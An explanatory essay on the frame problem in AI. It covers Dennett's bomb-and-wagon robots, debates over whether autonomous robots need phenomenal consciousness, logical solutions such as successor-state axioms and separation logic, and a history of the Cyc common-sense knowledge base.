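# Can better software abstraction solve the frame problem, or do robots need phenomenal states?

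## The dispute about robots, unforeseen situations and feeling

The frame problem is the difficulty of getting an artificial agent to act on what matters in a situation without examining everything that does not. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first posed it in 1969 in a narrow form, for programs that reason in formal logic, and philosophers later took it up as a puzzle about intelligence in general. In the dispute about robots, some people hold that engineers can build a robot that manages on its own in the everyday world without giving it felt experience. Others reply that nobody can write down in advance what such a robot should do in every situation it may meet, and some of them conclude that it needs feeling to handle the situations its designers did not foresee.

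The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1987). A robot, R1, needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and does so. The bomb is also on the wagon, so it comes out too. R1's store of facts includes the bomb's position, but its program derives only the intended effect of pulling the wagon and misses the side effect.

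The designers therefore build R1D1, which derives side effects as well. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has begun a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding items to the list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again. R2D1's program must derive and inspect each implication before labelling it, so the labels save no work. The list is also endless, as *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, points out. If the wheels turn fewer times than the room has walls, they also turn fewer times than the number of walls plus one, plus two, and so on forever.

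More knowledge would not help these robots. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has the correct probability for every effect of its action, such as 0.5 that the door will open inwards, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as it moves. Only the last figure matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among the others before the bomb explodes.

People use the name "frame problem" for two different difficulties. The narrow frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) gives the example of blocks on a table, where moving a block does not normally change its colour. The wide frame problem is how an agent finds what is relevant to its situation without examining everything that is not, and this is where R1D1 and R2D1 fail. According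 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved the narrow problem, but the wide one remains a threat for philosophers who take thinking to be inference over sentence-like representations. Confusing the two makes the matter look more settled than it is. One commenter in a LessWrong forum thread, *(some thoughts on frames, grounding symbols, and Cyc)*, calls the frame problem algorithmic because programmers once did not know how to update states efficiently and now they do. That is a fair description of the narrow problem, but efficient updating would not enable R2D1 to find what is relevant.

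### Feeling and access

"Consciousness" is just as ambiguous. A phenomenal state is one that it feels like something to be in, such as the throb of a burnt finger. The philosopher Ned Block (1995) admits in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* that he cannot define the notion without circularity. He thinks we can only point to cases, such as seeing, hearing, smelling and having a pain.

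Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not any feeling comes with it. Someone who remembers that the pharmacy closes at six can work out when to leave, tell a neighbour, and set off in time. Block's definition, which Stoljar examines in *In Praise of Poise*, requires only that the information be "poised" for such uses, not that it be in use at every moment.

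In people, feeling and information usually occur together. When a cook burns a finger on a hot pan, the finger throbs and the cook also learns that the pan is hot. That information leads the cook to fetch a cloth and warn everyone else in the kitchen, but it is easy to credit the throb instead.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for feeling robots runs as follows.

1. An autonomous agent will meet situations that nobody foresaw.
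2. No finite list of hand-specified responses (rules that a person writes in advance for given kinds of situation) fits all of them.
3. Only phenomenal states could produce fitting responses to the rest.
4. So an autonomous agent needs phenomenal states.

Step 4 is the necessity claim, that robots need phenomenal states to behave autonomously. The opposing engineering claim is that people can build autonomous robots without such states. The coverage argument, that no finite set of hand-specified responses fits every situation, supports only step 2.

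A designer can avoid the argument at step 1 by keeping the robot in a closed world. The philosopher William Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, grants that the designer of a microworld can decree what is relevant to what, and that the programs in it will then do well. He adds that it seems impossible to list every relation of relevance for a machine on its own in the real world. This is the usual form of the coverage argument. A defender of the engineering claim can answer it with better abstraction, which means treating many situations as one by ignoring some of their features, so that a short list of rules covers many cases.

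The same defender can also concede step 2 and attack step 3. Even if no list is long enough, it follows that robots need feelings only if lists and feelings are the only ways to produce behaviour, and they are not. A chess program that searches ahead has no stored reply to most of the positions it reaches, and few people infer that it feels anything. Learning may be another way. *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, a post on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog, notes that even rudimentary robots can learn to withdraw a damaged limb. They need sensors for this, but it is hard to see why they would need feelings. *Robots React, but Can They Feel?* extends the point to emotion: a synthetic version of fear could reorganise a robot's priorities as fear does an animal's, but this would leave open whether the robot felt afraid.

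One argument for step 3 draws on cases of epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and who carried on mechanically, reportedly without any consciousness. The philosopher John Searle reasoned that since consciousness and flexible, creative behaviour disappear together, one function of consciousness is to promote flexibility. If he is right, that is close to what step 3 needs. Block objects that this kind of reasoning transfers an obvious function of access consciousness to phenomenal consciousness. A seizure that cuts off both does not show which of the two the flexibility depended on.

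However, Block does not conclude that feeling has no effect. He compares it to the water in a hydraulic computer, which stops without water even though an electrical computer could run the same computation. Feeling might likewise do indispensable work in human beings and still be only one way of getting that work done, whereas step 3, the necessity claim, requires that there be no other way.

A later post on Conscious Entities asks whether we need robots to be conscious, and observes that robots have tended to lack the ability to plan for new situations, partly because of the limits of pre-programmed routines. Its author thinks that consciousness supplies this ability, but he means access consciousness. He denies that phenomenal consciousness affects behaviour at all, appealing to the philosophical zombie, an imagined double that behaves as we do and feels nothing. One commenter concludes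 that designers need to build only the capacities that accompany experience and don't need to worry about experience itself. Another replies that access consciousness consists of concepts built out of phenomenal ones, so there would be no access without feeling. That would be enough to establish step 3, but the commenter offers it as an opinion and gives no evidence for it.

Someone can accept the necessity claim and still be optimistic about robots. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, suspects that we cannot properly describe many intelligent performances without including consciousness. Her example is a difficult yoga pose, a forearm balance, in which the performer is keenly aware of where her weight lies and which nobody is known to perform unconsciously. Yet Miracchi is optimistic that engineers who organise computation, body and environment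 in the right way will build agents that can do what intelligent agents do. On her view, a sufficiently capable robot might turn out to feel. The yoga example is weaker than she needs, because it shows how people balance on their forearms, and a machine with good enough sensors might do it differently.

### Thirty features

People use abstraction so routinely that they hardly notice it. *The Value of Abstraction* describes a camper who is west of a river and whose tent is on the east side. The camper thinks "cross the river, then walk to camp", without planning the angle of each leg at each step. How much could this kind of abstraction help a robot with a list of rules?

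Suppose a designer describes every situation in Dennett's room by thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether the battery is on the wagon, whether the bomb is on the wagon, and whether the lamp is lit. These features allow 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion situations. A programmer who wrote one response per second, nonstop, would need 34 years to cover them all.

Suppose the programmer writes a rule that tests only three features: if the battery is on the wagon and both the wagon and the bomb are in the room, pull the wagon out. The other 27 features may take any values, so this rule covers 2^27 situations (about 134 million), an eighth of the total. Eight rules, one for each combination of the three features' values, cover every situation. Adding a thirty-first feature would double the number of situations, but eight rules would still cover them all. The coverage argument therefore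 fails if it rests only on the number of situations.

But this is the rule R1 followed. In half of the 134 million situations it covers, the bomb is on the wagon, and a robot following the rule drags the bomb along. It is easy to write a rule that covers every situation, since "do nothing" does, but hard to write one that gives the right action in each. After the explosion, it is obvious that the designer should have tested for the bomb on the wagon. Beforehand, there are 4,060 ways to choose three features out of thirty, and counting them gives no reason to prefer one over another. Someone or something still has to pick the features that matter, which is the wide frame problem again.

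The designer also can't choose the relevant features once and for all, because they depend on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. The designer might add rules that say which features count in which context, but the robot would need features already selected as relevant to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress. Ruling out unlikely features at the start won't help either if Jerry Fodor was right that anything could turn out to be relevant.

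Another difficulty is that someone chose the thirty features too, and assumed that the robot could read them off its sensors. Miracchi gives a case where this assumption looks doubtful. Most people follow the rule that if a colleague invites you to dinner, you bring a gift. The invitation may come in speech or by email, in many different wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. In another setting, the same words are a request for advice on how to invite somebody else. "This is an invitation" counts as one yes-or-no feature on paper, but no fixed pattern of sound or text corresponds to it. Miracchi infers that formal rules can imitate this kind of sensitivity only in tightly controlled conditions. Her example does count against a definition that a programmer writes by hand. It is much less clear that it counts against a system that has learned from a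 great many invitations, so her conclusion seems broader than the example supports.

### Who or what does the choosing

Abstraction can come from a programmer or from data, and the coverage argument bears on the two quite differently.

Earlier examples of the programmer's version include Marvin Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts", stored stereotypes of everyday situations that specified what a program should attend to and what it should take for granted. Dennett judged that such systems perform respectably when situations fit the stereotypes but cannot recover gracefully when they don't. The designer then adds a provision for each case that goes wrong. Seager argues that the method is circular, because sorting knowledge into packages of mutually relevant facts requires already being able to tell what is relevant to what. The programmer uses that ability to do the sorting, and the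 robot receives only the results, which work well until it meets something the programmer did not anticipate.

A program can do this work itself by learning. There are only 4,060 possible triples, so a program with a record of past attempts could test them all and keep the one that best predicts when pulling the wagon saves the battery. No step in this procedure involves feeling. Someone has to tell the program that saving the battery counts as success, but not that the bomb's position matters.

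Brown University (2018) reported a real, small-scale case in which a robot, Ana, had to move a bottle from a cooler to a cupboard. Opening the cupboard would block a light switch, so Ana turned the switch off first, then opened the cupboard and went back for the bottle. R1 missed this sort of side effect. George Konidaris, one of the researchers, said that the team had supplied none of the abstract representations the task required. Once Ana had learned them, it found the plan in about four milliseconds.

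A program that learns its abstractions from recorded attempts has no reason to test for a bomb on the wagon if the bomb was never there in any of them. It may also learn features that work for the wrong reasons. Seager cites a 2016 experiment with an image classifier that correctly labelled photographs of a volcano, foxes, bananas and an ambulance. After the experimenters made changes almost too small for a person to see, it labelled them all as mushrooms. The experiment shows that a program can sort a great many cases correctly while relying on something other than what a person would call relevant, though the system is old and one such failure does not show that learning must fail.

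Whether better abstraction can solve the frame problem may therefore depend on whether a programmer or the system itself chooses the relevant features. A programmer would have to decide in advance what will matter in situations nobody has foreseen, so the prospects for that approach in an open world are poor. If the system learns the features, it is an empirical question how well they carry over to situations unlike those it learned from. Even if they carry over poorly, step 3 does not follow unless there is also reason to think that feeling would make up the shortfall.

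The standard in the coverage argument is fitting every situation, which people do not manage. Seager retells the story of a worker who was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour and lit a cigarette lighter to see how high the water had risen. He presumably had normal phenomenal states and made the mistake anyway. Dennett suspects that people do not plan especially well, and mostly stay out of trouble by remembering stories about fools who painted themselves into corners and by checking frequently how things are going. A robot that did the same would still make mistakes, and the fair comparison is with how often people make them and how well they recover.

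## Logic and program verification: stating what an action leaves unchanged

Abstraction by programmers has succeeded most clearly on the narrow frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes discovered in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would choose actions by proving, in a formal language, that they would achieve its goal. As an example, they tried to prove that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. Their premises included that the caller has a telephone and that the friend is at home. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that either would still be true after the caller consulted the phone book. They patched the proof with an extra premise, which they admitted was "quite ad hoc".

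### A robot's room in logic

McCarthy and Hayes wrote the proof in the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant, and a fluent is a property that can change from one situation to another, such as whether a lamp is lit. The term do(a, s) denotes the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Nobody could describe a situation completely, so the programmer states a few facts about it and the program deduces others.

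Take the room in Dennett's story, with a lit lamp, a wagon, and a robot that can pull the wagon out. An effect axiom states what an action changes:

Outside(wagon, do(pull, s))

In words, the wagon is outside after the robot has pulled it. Is the lamp still lit? Any person would assume so, but the program cannot prove it, because the axiom would also be true in a world where pulling the wagon put the lamp out. The programmer has to add a frame axiom:

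Lit(lamp, s) → Lit(lamp, do(pull, s))

The programmer needs one axiom to state that if the lamp is lit before the robot pulls the wagon, it is lit afterwards. The colour of the walls needs another, the position of the key another, and so on for every other action. McCarthy and Hayes reckoned that n actions and m fluents (properties that can change) might require mn such axioms, so 10 actions and 50 fluents could need up to about 500. The figure is slightly lower because each action changes a few properties, which then need no such axiom. But Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, allow two axioms for each pair of action and property, one for a property that stays true and one for a property that stays false, which brings the total to about 1,000.

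### Whatever is not listed stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing only the fluents that an action changes and presuming that the others stay as they were. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1971, took this approach. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. To model pulling the wagon outside, the program deletes "the wagon is in the room", adds "the wagon is outside" and keeps every other fact. "The lamp is lit" is on neither list, so it stays without a frame axiom. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, because the program leaves alone whatever the action has not disturbed.

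But "the bomb is in the room" is also on neither list, so a robot using these lists would make R1's mistake and believe it had left the bomb behind. STRIPS-style lists also handle partial knowledge badly. Suppose the robot knows only that the key is in the left drawer or the right drawer, and it empties the left one into a bin. The statement "the key is in one of the two drawers" may now be false, but the program keeps it because it matches nothing on a list of simple facts to delete.

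The STRIPS rule is part of a program's updating procedure, whereas McCarthy wanted to state the same idea within logic. This is difficult because ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The assumption that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise requires that a new premise can remove one. For example, if a program has concluded that a block is still red after a move, and is then told that the block landed in a pot of paint, it should withdraw the conclusion.

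### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy proposed circumscription, which would replace all 500 axioms with one if it worked. The programmer writes a single persistence axiom: a fact that holds before an action also holds after it, unless the fact is "abnormal" with respect to that action. A model is a complete story that fits the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

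Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked whether it did. Their example, now known as the Yale shooting problem, starts with a living man whom later writers call Fred. Loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, which counts as an abnormality because he would otherwise have stayed alive. Everything else persists unless it is abnormal. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots.

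Reasoning forwards gives the expected story. Fred is alive after the gun is loaded, because nothing in the axioms makes loading it harm him. The gun stays loaded during the wait, because nothing makes waiting unload it, so the shot kills Fred. His death is the only abnormality in the story.

We can now reason backwards, assuming that nothing abnormal happens to Fred at the last step, so he survives. A loaded gun would have killed him, so the gun was not loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is the only abnormality in this story.

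| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected story | Fred alive | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead | Fred stops being alive |
| Unwanted story | Fred alive | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded | Fred alive | Gun stops being loaded |

Every story that fits the axioms contains at least one abnormality, and neither of these two stories' sets of abnormalities is a proper subset of the other's, so both stories are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead at the end, which we already knew.

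A person rejects the unwanted story because nothing caused the gun to unload, but counting a change as abnormal ignores its cause. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring stories in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which gives the expected result that Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott doubted that this was always right, since if several years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that the result depended mainly on the preference for late changes, which researchers had to justify separately. This criticism seems fair, because the hope had been for a general principle that would give sensible conclusions in any domain, but choosing this preference required knowing the sensible conclusion first.

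Hanks and McDermott thought that other logics of default reasoning had the same defect. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz replies that they never tested Raymond Reiter's 1980 rule, under which a fact persists if assuming so is consistent. Researchers later got this rule to work by writing the effects of actions as one-way rules of inference. A program can then infer that the shot kills Fred if the gun is loaded, but it cannot infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded, which is the inference the unwanted story depends on.

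### One axiom for each property

In 1991 Reiter published a solution in ordinary logic, with no minimising at all. For each property, the programmer collects every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and then assumes that nothing is missing. The result is a successor-state axiom. Brachman and Levesque give one for the property of being broken, which for a single robot and a single bomb comes to this:

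Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x)) ∨ (a = explode(bomb) ∧ NextTo(bomb, x, s)) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". An object is broken after an action if and only if the robot has just dropped it and it is fragile, or a bomb has just exploded next to it, or it was already broken and the robot has not just repaired it. If the robot paints an intact vase, the vase stays intact because painting is neither dropping nor exploding, so the programmer does not have to mention painting.

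The same method handles the example of Fred. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not empty it. Waiting does not empty the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and the shot kills Fred.

With 10 actions and 50 properties, the programmer writes 50 successor-state axioms instead of about 500 frame axioms. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) adds one precondition axiom per action, for a total of 60. The program also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different, because otherwise it could not prove that painting and dropping are different actions. Ten actions make 45 pairs, but a computer can generate these axioms. The successor-state axioms stay short as long as few actions affect any one property.

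This is a very effective abstraction. The variable a stands for any action, so the axiom treats actions as different as painting and whistling alike, as events that break nothing. If the designer gives the robot an eleventh action, whistling, all 50 axioms stay as they are. But if the eleventh action is sitting on things, the designer must revise the axiom for "broken", or the program can prove that a crushed vase is intact.

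Reiter called his solution simple "(sometimes)" in the title of his paper. According to Soutchanski, it applies to actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and can be described without their duration, and it assumes that the programmer has spelled out all their indirect effects. It doesn't cover a coin toss, for example, because the outcome is uncertain. A short set of axioms also doesn't guarantee quick reasoning. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that successor-state axioms solve the "representational" problem of writing the facts down, but says that an "inferential" problem remains. A program that uses these axioms to track 50 properties through 100 actions has to apply them 5,000 times, mostly to establish that nothing has changed. Thielscher's alternative, the fluent calculus, updates a description of the whole state, much as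 STRIPS does.

### What a procedure does not touch

Software engineers meet the same problem when they specify what a procedure should do. Lespérance, in *Reasoning about Actions and SitCalc*, describes a procedure called openAllDoors. Its precondition is that the robot is in a control room, and its effect is that all closed doors open. A procedure that opened the doors and also switched off the lights would meet this specification. To exclude it, the specification must also state that nothing else changes.

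Computer memory adds a complication, because two names can refer to the same cell. Suppose the cells at addresses x and y each hold 3, and a program then stores 5 at x. The cell at y still holds 3 if x and y are different addresses; otherwise it holds 5. A programmer could state for every pair of addresses that they differ, but a thousand cells make 499,500 pairs.

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, avoids this with a special form of "and". The formula P * Q means that P describes one part of memory and Q describes a separate part. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, then Q is true when it finishes. It also requires that C use no existing memory except what P describes. The frame rule is:

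From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

R can be any description of the rest of memory, provided that C does not change the value of a variable that R mentions. To apply the rule to the two cells, write x ↦ 3 for "the cell at address x holds 3". The effect of the command on its own cell is:

{x ↦ 3} store 5 at x {x ↦ 5}

Taking R to be y ↦ 3, the frame rule gives:

{x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3} store 5 at x {x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 3}

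The star ensures that x and y are different cells, so the cell at y still holds 3. R could describe a million other cells without the programmer having to write anything more about the command.

The rule is useful in practice because it lets a checking program analyse a procedure once, considering only the memory that the procedure touches, and reuse the result wherever other code calls it. Automated checkers built on this idea, such as Facebook's Infer, have run on industrial codebases of tens of millions of lines. They can also determine which memory a procedure needs. This is more impressive than anything the robots in Dennett's room achieve, but the checker's task is much easier because the programming language defines what every command does, and the memory has no side effects that its designers left out.

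### Exceptions and side effects

The qualification problem is one of two related problems that have proved harder. An action's success depends on more conditions than anyone can list. McCarthy and Hayes noticed this in their own example of a phone call. Someone might have torn out the page with the friend's number or inked over it, the caller might be blind, or the telephone system might be out of order, and they could add as many further difficulties as they liked. The earlier coverage argument therefore applies even to a single phone call.

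In Soutchanski's account, Reiter's method sets the problem aside by ignoring "minor" qualifications and assuming that the programmer has stated all the preconditions. Default reasoning does better because the programmer can write that dialling normally leads to a conversation and add exceptions later without rewriting the rule. The robot can then dial without first proving that nobody has inked over the number, which is roughly what people do. But someone still has to supply the exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), researchers have given this problem relatively little attention. The standard treatments do not distinguish an action nobody could attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from one that a person can attempt but that will probably fail, such as withdrawing more money than the account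 holds. A robot that plans ahead needs this distinction to decide what to do if an attempt fails.

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects, such as the movement of R1's bomb when R1 pulls the wagon. The designer should not have to list everything that might be on the wagon when describing the action of pulling it. It would be better to state a general law that whatever is on the wagon is wherever the wagon is. Such laws are difficult to combine with the assumption that everything else stays the same.

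The same encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a car. A law states that if the ignition is on and the battery is not dead, the engine is running. The driver turns the key when the battery is good and the engine is not running. The law can remain true because the engine starts, or because the battery dies and the engine stays off. Each outcome involves one change besides the ignition, so a preference for fewer changes cannot decide between them. Hudson Turner's 1999 solution treats the law as causal. A good battery and a switched-on ignition cause the engine to run, but the engine not running does not cause the battery to be dead. As with Fred's gun, the solution is to prevent the program from applying a law in reverse when it makes predictions.

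This has worked outside toy examples. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether astronauts could still manoeuvre the Space Shuttle after several parts of its control system had failed. Its designers specified only that flipping a switch changes the switch's position, and the program derived the other effects from rules describing the system. They used Reiter's 1980 default because successor-state methods do not extend easily to indirect effects of this kind. The ramification problem therefore looks largely solved for devices whose workings engineers can write down. The RCS Advisor is much weaker evidence that it can be solved for kitchens and streets, where nobody has a complete set of such rules.

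### Who chose the properties

Murray Shanahan, the computer scientist who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". He means that several solutions are now good enough for work in logic-based AI, and the evidence supports him. He notes that researchers are still improving them, and a full solution also has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes and continuous change. None of these methods involves feeling, so the engineering claim is well supported for worlds that somebody has already described.

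The methods depend on how the world is described, because the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged is true only for some choices of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed this by inventing a property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies, correctly, that logic can represent this concisely, but this gives a designer no reason to leave fridgeons out.

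Other invented properties, such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", would lead a program to false conclusions. "Grue" applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. If a designer included it among the fluents, a program that assumed grue things stay grue could infer that an emerald will turn blue on that date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI argues that no sensible designer would include it, since designers pick a small set of features they consider important, much as a statistician picks variables. This is a good answer to Goodman's example, but the entry also says that its author knows of no systematic account of how to pick the features.

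Besides choosing the properties, the designer must know which actions can affect each one. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, offers an efficient method related to Reiter's, and suggests that it may ultimately be limited by the lack of a uniform way to decide which actions can affect a given property.

In Dennett's example, a designer can fix R1 by representing what is on the wagon and adding a law that things on a wagon move with it. The program will then prove that the bomb comes out with the battery. But if the designer had never thought to represent what was on the wagon, R1 could have had fifty correct axioms about everything else in the room and still dragged out the bomb. The fix also would not help R1D1, which ran out of time working through irrelevant side effects.

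## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

The obvious remedy for R1 is more knowledge of the everyday world, and Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write such knowledge down. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 with an initial budget of $50 million, according to Copeland's *CYC* (1997).

Lenat wanted the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). To find more, his staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet". If "head" were changed to "roof", "its" would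 refer to the barn instead of the horse. Readers know this because horses have heads and barns have roofs, so facts of this kind went into Cyc.

### Assertions, concepts and microtheories

Each piece of knowledge in Cyc is an assertion in CycL, a formal language based on logic. In ordinary logical notation, "people love their children" is:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) → loves(x, y))

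In words, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are defaults, which hold unless something more specific overrides them. For example, teachers typically sit for much of the day, but gym teachers don't, unless they have a broken leg.

Cyc's concepts form a hierarchy, in which a horse is an animal and an animal is a physical object. Staff try to attach each assertion to the most general concept it fits. For example, they can generalise "two horses never share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", which also covers cups and cars. This is only a default, since semi-detached houses share a wall. They could not extend it to everything that objects have, because two objects often share an owner.

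Cyc can infer facts from general rules, so its staff don't have to enter every fact by hand. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would take about a hundred million rules to state, pair by pair, that the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing are distinct (for example, that no moose is a mouse). Cyc's staff instead linked the program to the biological classification of species and wrote one rule: if neither of two groups falls under the other, assume that they have no members in common. Cyc can also work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although nobody entered that fact.

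Some assertions hold only in certain contexts, which Cyc's builders call microtheories. Cyc can list several Jedi in its Star Wars microtheory and return none in its real-world one without contradicting itself. Microtheories can also inherit assertions from one another, so the one for Canadian professional hockey includes those about Canadian sports and professional sports. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories. They make reasoning faster because a program working on a question about hockey can ignore most of the other assertions. In effect, the people who write a microtheory decide by hand which assertions are relevant to such questions.

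### A daughter's first step

Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program starts from a description in logic, in which person p has a daughter d, p sees an event in which d walks, and d has never walked before. It then needs six rules to answer the question.

| Rule | What follows |
|---|---|
| A daughter is one of a person's children | d is p's child |
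| People love their children | p loves d |
| Someone who sees an event knows what happened and who did it | p knows that d is walking |
| Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment | d has accomplished something significant |
| Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy | p is happy |
| People smile when something makes them happy | p is smiling |

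The program reaches this result by assuming that p is not smiling and deriving a contradiction. It can then print the chain of steps as an explanation. The conclusion is only likely, because each rule has exceptions, and the risk of error grows with the length of the chain. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, all hundred would be right only 37% of the time.

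Cyc had the same difficulty as R1D1. It included a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle draw any conclusion that follows from a set of assertions. Lenat noticed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. His team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without going through Texas, the United States and the Earth. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asks how they avoid so many steps, and often writes their shortcut into a new reasoner. This is good evidence that a program can avoid R1D1's failure in a given field, although the experts had to supply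 the shortcut as well as the facts.

### Forty years of results

By 1995 the project had taken about a hundred person-years and produced about a million assertions. Lenat and Marcus put the total at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions by 2023, and Liu, in *Cyc*, gives 30 million rules and $200 million. On these figures, each rule cost about $7 and took about eight minutes of work, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and including the time spent on the reasoners. These amounts are modest, but nobody knows how many rules would be enough.

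Lenat thought that once people had "primed the pump" with enough knowledge, Cyc would learn the rest by reading. In the early 1990s he expected it to reach this point by about 1995. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that he attributed the project's move into commercial work partly to "the doneness of Cyc". Yet in 2023 staff were still checking each new axiom by hand.

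Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. The chains generally implied something else that the researchers could check in patients' records, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D.

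These are real uses, and the insider-dealing case does depend on common sense. But the company also interviewed experts and entered new knowledge for each client, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the general knowledge base. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Marcus later became Lenat's co-author, so he was hardly hostile to the project.

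Outsiders' reports on Cyc were mostly discouraging. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a list of test questions. According to *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list post from 2001, he barely got into the list, and Cyc seemed to cover less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led him to expect. Copeland reviewed Cyc's treatment of the frame problem and other philosophical problems and found the solutions disappointing. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, wrote that AI researchers regarded the project as "a very elaborate failure". He was reporting opinion rather than a test result, and he thought that Cyc's team could improve its standing by showing one task at which the program visibly excelled.

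Lenat died in 2023, but the project continues, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). The same paper says that commercially successful databases such as Google's knowledge graph have mostly avoided everyday common sense. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) observes that Cyc's approach has not spread through AI research, possibly because the system is closed. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how much Cyc covers. Liu concludes that Cyc has failed and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence, which seems right if Cyc is judged by Lenat's original ambition.

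### Dreyfus's regress

Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble for this kind of project much earlier. He criticized frames, which Minsky proposed in 1974 as stored stereotypes of everyday situations. The frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the features that normally matter, such as guests, presents and food. Each slot can have a default, so a program assumes there is a cake unless it is told otherwise. The frame has no slot for the number of floorboards, so the program never considers it.

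Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, argues that this does not solve the problem. Before the program can use the birthday frame, it has to recognise that it is at a birthday party, which means picking out the relevant facts, such as the candles and the wrapping paper, from everything else in the room. But frames were supposed to pick out the relevant facts, so the program needs another frame for recognising parties, then another for recognising when to use that one, and so on without end.

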